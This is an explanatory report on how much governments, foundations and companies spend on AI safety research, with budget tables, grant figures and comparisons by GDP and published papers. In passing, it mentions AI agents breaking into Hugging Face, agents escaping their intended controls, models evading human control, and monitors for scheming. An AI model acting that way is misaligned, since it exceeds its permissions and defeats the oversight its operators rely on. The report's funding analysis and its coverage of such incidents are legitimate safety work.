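The largest British grant programme outside the institute is Safeguarded AI, for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency that funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million. The programme originally aimed to provide mathematical guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. Researchers would write a model of the setting in which the AI acts, such as an electricity grid, and specify precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. For each plan, the AI would have to supply a proof that the chance of an unacceptable outcome in the model stayed below a set limit. A simpler program would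 check the proof and block the plan if the check failed.

The approach is appealing because people would not need to trust or even understand the AI, only the program that checks its proofs. The difficulty is the model of the world, because a proof does not protect against events that the model leaves out. An electricity grid is much easier to model than a conversation or a company.

ARIA funds many other subjects, so only the £59 million for Safeguarded AI should count as spending on safety research. If ARIA spent it evenly over four years, that would be about £15 million a year, or 8% of ARIA's total 2025/26 budget of £184 million.

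### The United States

American public money for AI safety research comes from at least three places. One is the safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, which is part of the standards agency NIST. For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million of its budget on the institute, but didn't guarantee that amount. That figure is too old to represent the center's current budget. A White House budget request wouldn't establish it either, because Congress can change or ignore the request. The center can also borrow staff from other agencies, which increases its capacity but not its budget.

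The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university research outside medicine, started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. It funds research on how to guarantee that systems that learn from data will stay safe, including in situations their designers did not expect. Part of the $20 million came from philanthropists rather than the government. The foundation also funds safety research through its ordinary computer science grants, but counting that money would require reading thousands of project descriptions and deciding which ones qualify.

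Military research is also hard to classify. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has funded work on protecting AI systems from inputs designed to fool them. One programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, studied attacks such as placing a pattern on an object so that a camera system misidentifies it. Most of this work counts as safety research only under the broad definition, but some of the methods may also apply to frontier models, and the Pentagon's secret research could include more relevant work. An American total that leaves out defence is therefore probably too low, but adding all research on reliable military AI would certainly make it too high.

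### Other countries and the European Union

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, and divides the work between grants to outside researchers and projects that the government directs. The grants go through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which makes it easier to separate research from the institute's other work.

India's sum is much smaller. The government approved about ₹205 million over five years, or roughly half a million dollars a year, for the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. That is 0.2% of the mission's total budget of about ₹104 billion. The projects include reducing bias and detecting deepfakes, which mostly fall outside the narrow definition of AI safety research.

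Singapore committed S$50 million in 2022 to a Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's safety institute two years later. Some of the money paid for research on privacy and secure data sharing that began before the centre worked on frontier AI, which makes the full amount hard to count as AI safety spending. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for its new institute. Calculating a yearly figure requires the exact budget period, and the first year of a new institute is usually a poor guide to later ones.

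Several governments placed their institutes inside larger organisations. Japan's is in an agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea's is in a large electronics research institute. France asked existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, to work together rather than creating a new legal entity. Using existing staff and buildings is a sensible way to start quickly, but an engineer who spends half the week testing language models may appear in the parent body's accounts as an ordinary employee.

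In the European Union, money for safety research can come from EU institutions or from member states. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act and pays for some testing to support enforcement. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, can fund safety projects at universities. DSIT estimates that the whole programme is worth more than £80 billion, but that figure is not a useful measure of safety spending because it also covers fields such as cancer and farming.

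European money is also easy to count twice. Member states pay into the EU budget, and some countries outside the EU pay to take part in its programmes. Britain contributed about £2 billion to these programmes in 2025/26. If an analyst counted part of that as British safety spending and also counted the European grants it helped fund, the total would include the same money twice. The simplest solution is to count money only where an agency awards it to a project.

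### China

Chinese state money for AI research comes from the National Natural Science Foundation, the science ministry's research programmes, and provincial and city governments. Some of it goes to state-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publish research on testing and aligning models. Their papers often list the grants that supported them, so readers can confirm that the Chinese state funds safety research, but it is much harder to work out how much it spends.

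A grant listed in a paper may support, for years, a whole research group that studies safety as only one of its subjects. Local governments can also provide computing power, buildings or subsidies, which do not look like research grants. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, but its budget, even if known, would reveal little about its member institutions' spending. Military research is mostly closed to outsiders, as it is in other countries.

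Chinese spending is also hard to estimate because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. An AI *anquan* programme might study whether models deceive their users, how to protect data from theft or how to keep politically forbidden content out of a chatbot's answers. Adding up every project that uses the word would greatly overestimate spending under the narrow definition, while counting only projects with "alignment" in the title would miss a lot of relevant work. A reasonable estimate would require classifying individual projects, and its range would probably be wide.

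### Making the figures comparable

The British institute's four-year budget shows how to turn an announcement into a number that can be set beside another country's.

1. **Find the yearly amount.** £240 million over four years is £60 million a year. The extra £120 million stays out for now, because it has no stated period.
2. **Convert it to dollars.** Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million.
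3. **Remove what is not research.** Suppose that 40% of the budget goes on routine tests, advice to ministers and administration. This leaves $48 million a year for research.
4. **Divide by GDP.** Britain's economy produces about £3 trillion a year, or roughly $4 trillion. Research spending is then about $12 for every $1 million of GDP, or 0.0012%.

The third step is the weakest, because the 40% is only an assumption. A true share of 20% would give a result of $16 per million, and 60% would give $8. This uncertainty is much larger than any error in the exchange rate or the GDP figure. Governments could remove most of it by publishing separate amounts for testing, research, grants and administration.

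Spreading the extra £120 million over three years would raise the yearly budget to £100 million. With the same 40% removed, the result would rise to about $20 per million. So the unstated spending period could matter as much as the unknown share that goes to research.

The exchange rate doesn't affect spending as a share of GDP, as long as both are in the same currency. Converting to dollars is only necessary for comparing or adding the sums themselves, and the choice of rate can then mislead. Salaries are much lower in India than in Britain, so a dollar pays for more of a researcher's time there, but advanced chips cost about the same everywhere. A market exchange rate therefore understates how many staff India can hire, while a rate adjusted for local prices overstates how much computing it can buy.

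The new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity will receive up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) points out that this support consists of resources and services, such as credits for using the companies' models, rather than cash. It should be counted separately because it isn't public spending and the companies set its stated value. A credit that a customer would buy for £1 million may cost the company much less to provide.

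### When "safety" becomes "security"

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The change brought the institute's budget closer to the narrow definition by dropping bias and misinformation, which had been part of its remit at launch. The match is still imperfect because the institute also works on fraud and child abuse images, which do not require a frontier model. The institute continued to work on loss of control after the name change. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) confirmed that it was studying whether models could evade human control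 and how inclined they were to act against people's intentions.

The word "security" has a larger effect on the spending around the institute. "AI security" can mean protecting people from AI, protecting AI systems from attackers, or using AI to protect something else, such as a hospital's computers. The October 2026 package contains all three. The table below adds the National Agentic Security Unit, a new body for monitoring AI agents that escape their intended controls. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the unit is part of the Budget.

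| Item | Sum | Is it AI safety research on the narrow definition? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Mostly |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Partly; it will also respond to incidents |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Mostly not; it will use AI to detect biological threats |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | No |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m | No; it will use AI to find weak points in infrastructure |
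| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Mostly not; it will use AI agents for cyber defence |

The UK government has announced £455 million for AI security, but the amount for AI safety research is closer to £120 million, or perhaps £160 million with all of the new unit. SecurityWorldMarket's *UK aims to stay one step ahead with new AI Security Research* describes an older announcement with the same ambiguity, for a laboratory that started with about £8 million of government money. The laboratory's stated purpose is to improve Britain's cyber resilience, although its name suggests research on the safety of AI.

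It makes more sense to report the defensive programmes separately, as spending on resilience, than to count them as AI safety research. Disease surveillance is also useful against natural outbreaks, and it doesn't help anyone find out whether a model is deceptive or how to keep it under control. There is still a case for including it, because if a model helps someone make a pathogen, early detection could save many lives even if the model itself is no safer. For a government trying to reduce the total harm from AI, £1 million for surveillance might well be worth more than £1 million for interpretability.

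Estimates of this spending can also be too low. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed loss of control among the risks the government might address through its cybersecurity bill, and gave the National Cyber Security Centre a role in planning for incidents with AI agents. Money for work on loss of control, one of the central problems in AI safety, may therefore start to appear in cybersecurity budgets, where a search for "safety" would miss it.

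## How much do foundations and companies spend, and who decides?

Private donors now promise more money for AI safety than governments publicly do. The November edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the grants platform Manifund, lists giving by thirteen funders. Its rows add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
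|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
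| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | Various | $7m | $33m |
| **Total** | | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |

Many of these figures are guesses. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview in 2026 by doubling the growth of a running total on Longview's website between January and June. Manifund later cut this to $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The overall total stayed at about $1.8 billion because new funders and higher estimates elsewhere made up the difference.

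The most important row is fairly reliable, since Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) publishes its own figures. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The digest gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, because it adds up two of the foundation's public grant lists, which cover a slightly different set of work and leave out some large grants.

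These are commitments, and many cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. So the $1 billion isn't directly comparable with a government institute's annual budget.

The table also counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, and other funders pass money through Manifund. But the rows most likely to contain other funders' money (Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) add up to $108 million for 2026, and removing all of them would lower the total by 6%.

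The definition of AI safety makes a bigger difference. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's programme: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only the last is clearly AI safety research on the narrow definition. If each area received an equal share of the estimated $250 million, model safety would get about $60 million. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising over $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Its figure for 2025 is zero, although the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it gave $40.5 million that December to 208 community organisations across the United States.

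### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is about as large as the British institute's planned budget for two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation will receive a base of $108 million, and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

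Resolution wants to make alignment research more rigorous, partly by having AI models do some of the theoretical work. Theory appeals partly because researchers can often check whether a result is correct, whereas a model can score higher on an experimental benchmark without becoming any safer. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. Salaries will be well above those at universities and most non-profits, but Resolution won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer their staff. Those offers help explain why safety research has become so expensive.

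The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution says the grant may lead to progress or to evidence of why alignment is hard, and either would be useful.

### Have governments overtaken philanthropists?

Governments overtook philanthropists in AI safety funding around 2023, if one counts only itemised grants (specific sums for specific recipients) and counts public programmes at their full announced value. Britain set aside £100 million, about $125 million at the time, for the body that became its safety institute. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave roughly $46 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $33 million to all its causes. If the British money is spread over just two years, the two foundations' combined giving exceeds Britain's for that year.

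Counts of itemised grants also miss private money that donors report only as a yearly total. Itemised grants from all public and private funders total about $335 million from January 2024 to June 2026, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025.

| Way of counting | Philanthropy | Governments | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums announced in 2023 | $79m (two foundations) | $125m (Britain only) | Governments |
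| Itemised sums, 2005 to mid-2026 | $415m | $339m | Philanthropy |
| Donor totals and yearly public budgets, 2025 | $566m | About $130m | Philanthropy |

The last row gives the best comparison of current spending, but its public figure is incomplete. That figure includes the British institute, Safeguarded AI, and the Canadian, American and Indian programmes, some of them at launch budgets, and omits China, the EU and military research. The omitted spending would have to exceed $430 million a year to change the result. This seems unlikely under the narrow definition, but nobody has the data to rule it out.

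The figure for even a single donor's spending depends heavily on which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving's public database shows about $28 million for technical safety research in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for that year when security, fieldbuilding and grants not listed in the database are included. Manifund uses estimates to try to fill such gaps in Trace, its database of grants. Trace covers $3.5 billion and over 800 funders, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some may be wrong.

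### What companies disclose

AI companies may well spend more on safety than all these donors, but outsiders can't check. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices, testified in court that about 200 people work on safety there. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists their teams, which build guardrails, run evaluations, apply the company's safety framework, train models to reflect human values, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate problems. Some of this work is research on safety methods, and some is quality control for OpenAI's own products. If each person cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the staff would cost $200 million a year, excluding computing.

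None of the leading developers appears to publish a yearly total for safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests "heavily" in the subject. A useful disclosure would separate research from routine testing and give staff, cash and computing power for each. It would also need to explain how the company counts alignment training that improves its products.

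Computing power is probably the largest unknown. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. One percent of that would be $500 million, almost as much as the thirteen funders gave in 2025.

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that it says adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system covers only the riskiest work, so OpenAI's total computing cost rises by less than 20%, and monitoring a company's own agents is mostly not research. OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Such a delay can be expensive but wouldn't appear in a safety budget.

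### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. It set up a Superalignment team to lead the work. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, reassigning about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the company's Superalignment team, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and one source said the shortage prevented its more ambitious experiments. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that put the team's share at 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

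The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power in total as the second. Even then, the 20% was of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips.

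The evidence about the team that was supposed to lead the work suggests that OpenAI isn't keeping its promise of computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and without published accounts it can't show that it is keeping the promise. It could argue that it promised the computing power to a research problem and not to one team, since its announcement said that many teams would contribute. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of the Superalignment team's research, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

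In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team, whose job was to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Its members moved to other roles. Reorganisations like this make it hard to track a company's safety effort by counting the people in teams with "alignment" in their names.

### The AI Safety Fund

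Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have jointly funded some outside research. In 2023 they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and later that year they joined with philanthropists to start the AI Safety Fund, which raised over $10 million. The companies paid only part of this, since Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the McGovern and Packard foundations also contributed. OpenAI alone would spend $10 million on computing in under two hours at the rate Brockman gave for 2026.

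The fund's latest grants, from December 2025, total just over $5 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's behaviour without seeing inside the model. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. The grants average about $450,000, which is enough for a small team but not for much computing power.

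The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so an industry body now manages money for research on its own members' products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent problems. Manifund found that the fund had no new grantees in 2026 and thinks it is winding down.

Companies have made other contributions since then, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million of computing power over five years. Like the companies' support for Britain's biosecurity laboratory, this is a donation in kind, and the donor set its value.

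### A few donors set the agenda

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the digest's total for 2025 and 54% of the total expected for 2026. It is trying to attract more donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million of its 2025 giving came from outside Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. But it gave over $1 billion to all causes that year, so the couple probably provided about four fifths of that. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The separate funds are therefore less independent of one another than they appear in the table, although his money hasn't necessarily been counted twice.

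Few people make the decisions within these organisations. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the foundation, says a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in their first year.

Private donors can move quickly because few people make the decisions. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, twelve days after first discussing it. Small groups can also back people with no track record. According to *Regranting in 2026*, four people with budgets on Manifund gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose that example while raising money, and such appeals rarely include failed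 grants. Still, a public agency would struggle to decide this quickly, and quick decisions are valuable while AI is changing every few months.

Relying on a single funder is risky. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Resolution would have to replace its entire income. AI safety groups lost a funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The FTX Future Fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety that year, and some recipients had to pay money back.

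Donors' interests also shape which research gets done. In its call for new AI safety organisations, Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk. That suits the narrow definition, but a researcher working on discrimination would need another funder. Some funders are also hard to approach. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for safety research. Researchers the grantmakers already know have a large advantage, and good ideas from others may never reach anyone who could fund them.

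Conflicts of interest could worsen as AI companies' shares become a source of donations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic did in November. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth. A fall in AI shares would then cut safety budgets, and a finding that made a developer delay a profitable model could make the researchers' donors poorer.

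The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. It owns a large part of OpenAI, and a committee of its board oversees safety at the company, according to the foundation's announcement that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had joined the board and the committee. A group that used the foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would be investigating its funder's main asset. But the committee gives the foundation a way to act on bad results, which an ordinary shareholder would lack.

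Some funders try to limit these conflicts. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI businesses, but by default gives the shares to a malaria charity so that Coefficient doesn't profit from the policies its grantees promote. Philanthropy can also pay for scrutiny that developers might not want to fund. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is receiving over $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years.

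### Where the recipients are

There is no complete breakdown of grants by country. Three American donors, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, account for over two thirds of the money expected in 2026. The recipients seem to be concentrated in English-speaking countries. Of the AI Safety Fund's eleven latest grantees, eight are American, two are British and one is Canadian. The data company Mercor accepts applications to its $5 million safety fund only from the United States and Britain.

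Astralis is an exception. It focuses on Europe and Asia, including China, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. In Berlin, the investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund with no geographic restrictions. Even if he spends it all in three years, he will spend about €17 million a year, roughly 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

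## Is safety research funded in proportion to AI development and across countries?

Private donors and the governments that publish figures put roughly $700 million into AI safety in 2025. People who call this disproportionate may be comparing it with spending on AI, each country's wealth and AI activity, the size of the risk, or the amount researchers could use well. These comparisons can give opposite answers. A country might spend a tiny fraction of its AI budget on safety and still give its few safety researchers all the money they can use well.

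### Compared with spending on AI

Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The $700 million for safety is 0.24% of that.

Both numbers in this ratio are uncertain. The $700 million includes training programmes and some work outside the narrow definition of AI safety research, so the research alone might be half that. The figure also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If that were $1 billion, which is only a guess, the total would be $1.7 billion. The table shows how the ratio changes with these assumptions and with the measure of AI investment.

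| AI investment in 2025 | Safety money of $350m | Safety money of $700m | Safety money of $1.7bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, generative AI only, worldwide: $170.9bn | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.99% |
| Private, United States: $285.9bn | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.59% |
| Private, worldwide: $344.7bn | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.49% |
| All corporate, worldwide: $581.7bn | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.29% |

The highest ratio is more than sixteen times the lowest, so a single percentage means little unless its terms are defined. Worldwide private investment is a better comparison than American private investment, because the safety money comes from several countries. But private investment counts money that companies raise and may spend over several years, and it leaves out what firms such as Google and Microsoft spend from their own profits. The corporate total adds mergers and acquisitions, in which a company can change owners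 without anyone doing more work on AI.

Safety's share is below 1% in every cell of the table, and this may not change quickly. The largest donors expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but private AI investment more than doubled in 2025. If investment grows as fast again in 2026, the donors' giving will rise by less than half as a share of it.

A low ratio of safety funding to total AI investment is not necessarily a problem, because much of that investment buys chips and data centres. A good testing method could work on many models, and its cost wouldn't double if companies built twice as many data centres. It is therefore fairer to compare safety funding with AI research budgets.

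### The proposal to spend a third

The best-known target for safety funding comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper's 25 authors include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

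Some researchers argue that safety problems need dedicated work because companies can't solve them just by training bigger models. More capable systems can be better at exploiting weak tests. These researchers also think that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They expect that more work could still make progress, since many of these problems have received comparatively little research.

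None of this justifies a share of one third rather than a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe the share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but they don't calculate it from the size of the risk or the cost of the research. The figure is best read as a judgement that safety should be one of the main things AI researchers work on.

The list of research areas is also broad, including interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks. A company could reach a third largely by relabelling work it already does to improve its products. Such a pledge is also hard to check, as OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power showed.

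A fixed share can also be wrong for a particular funder. India's national AI programme spends about 0.2% of its budget on safe and trusted AI. Raising this to a third would cost about ₹35 billion, and India has few developers of frontier models to study. For a leading developer, a third could be too little if its next model were dangerous and nobody knew how to control it. The target also measures spending rather than results, so a company could meet it and still release an unsafe model.

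The main advantage of a percentage is that safety research grows with AI development without anyone negotiating a new sum each year. If only one company moves a third of its researchers to safety, it risks falling behind. That risk could be smaller if all the leading companies adopted the percentage together.

Published papers give a rough idea of how far companies are from the target. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. It classified 18% of the papers from five leading companies (383 of 2,157) as safety and reliability research, compared with 13% at six American universities. The true share of the companies' research is probably lower, because they have reasons to publish safety work and to keep valuable methods for improving models secret.

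Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. A company could therefore spend a third of its budget on safety and still neglect some of the harms its products cause.

Public funders are even harder to assess. Stanford HAI reports that American agencies awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The American safety institute's launch budget of up to $10 million was at most 0.6% of that average. Britain awarded $454 million in AI contracts in 2024, and its institute's budget for the following year was about a fifth of that. These contracts cover much more than research and may not include the institute, but Britain is clearly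 much closer to a third than the United States is.

### Compared with each country's wealth and AI industry

Sharing costs according to countries' wealth is reasonable if everyone benefits from safer AI and richer countries can afford to pay more. If those who create a risk should pay to reduce it, costs can reasonably be shared according to the size of each country's AI industry. The table uses both measures for the four governments with usable yearly figures.

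| Country | Yearly sum for its safety institute or programme | Per million of GDP | Share of private AI investment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m | £22 | 1.5% |
| Canada | C$10m | C$3 | 0.2% |
| United States | Up to $10m | $0.30 | 0.003% |
| India | ₹41m | ₹0.12 | 0.01% |

Britain spends the most on AI safety research relative to both GDP and private AI investment. As a share of GDP, it spends about seventy times as much as the United States. The gap is even wider relative to private AI investment, because American companies attract so much of it. The American figure is from 2024 and leaves out university grants and military research, but that funding would have to be very large to close the gap.

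The United States provides a great deal of money for AI safety when philanthropy is included, but most of the visible funding comes from a few donors rather than taxpayers. Coefficient Giving alone committed about $13 for every million dollars of American GDP in 2025.

### Safety papers by country

Data on research papers is available for more countries than data on budgets. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts AI research articles worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. A newer edition covers 2019 to 2024. The table combines ETO's figures for safety articles and for all AI articles, and the last column shows safety articles as a share of the total.

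| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world's safety articles | Share of world's AI articles | Safety articles per 1,000 AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 14% | 45 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 4% | 39 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 2% | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 4% | 32 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 2% | 29 |
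| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 2% | 25 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 25% | 15 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 10% | 12 |

The share of AI articles that are about safety is three times as high among American researchers as among Chinese researchers. China produces a quarter of the world's AI articles but an eighth of those on safety, and India's share of safety articles is even further below its share of AI articles.

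China and India are catching up. Their output of safety articles grew much faster than their output of AI articles overall, which rose by 119% in China and 212% in India over the same period. Safety's share of AI research therefore roughly doubled in China and grew fivefold in India, while it rose by about a quarter in the United States. India started from a very low base, and its safety articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones.

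These counts depend on a broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on making AI systems do their job with minimal harmful side effects in real conditions. This includes explainability, bias and robustness as well as alignment, but excludes most work on privacy.

A computer program called a classifier identifies which articles qualify. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers labelled 256 of the same articles and agreed with the staff's labels 75% of the time, so people often disagree about what counts. The team then wrote 83 rules, mostly matching words, venues or dates, and used them to label thousands more articles to train the classifier.

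For every 100 real safety articles in a test, the classifier found about 80 and wrongly added about 29 others, so its total was about 9% too high. Safety articles are probably rarer in the full database than in the test, so wrongly added articles could make up a larger share of the total there.

The database covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, which leaves out a lot of Chinese research. This makes China's total too low, but it doesn't necessarily distort the ratio of safety research to other AI research, since articles of both kinds are missing. China's 15 per 1,000 would be too low only if safety work made up a larger share of its Chinese-language research than of its English-language research, which nobody seems to have measured.

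The two editions also can't show a trend. Articles with American authors made up 30% of safety articles in the older edition and 21% in the newer one, and their number fell even though the newer edition covers a more productive period. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved information about authors' institutions, which may explain much of this. ETO counts an article with authors in two countries fully for both. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) divides the credit instead, and puts China's share of all AI publications in 2025 at 36% and the American share at 12%. China's lead in AI research as a whole therefore does not depend on how ETO counts joint articles.

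A narrower count shows much faster growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It treated explainability, truthfulness and fairness as separate fields from safety. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, not counting the last of that year's conferences. Most of the rise came after 2023.

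These conferences attract many people who work on the most advanced models, so their 8.3% doesn't contradict ETO's much lower figure for AI research everywhere. Over all the years, 657 of the papers were on interpretability and only nine were on control, or keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. The count leaves out blog posts and reports, where some control research appears.

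Safety's share of papers is much larger than its share of money, probably because a paper can be cheap to produce while AI investment includes data centres. Papers also don't show who paid for them, so they are better evidence of what researchers choose to study than of what governments fund.

### Compared with the size of the risk

A country could match every other country's spending and still spend too little if the danger were large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out the right amount from the value people place on their own lives. He starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person of about $85,000.

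Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of human extinction. Spending more means consuming less now but having a better chance of living through the danger. The best choice is the point where the last dollar would do equal good either way, which gives this equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

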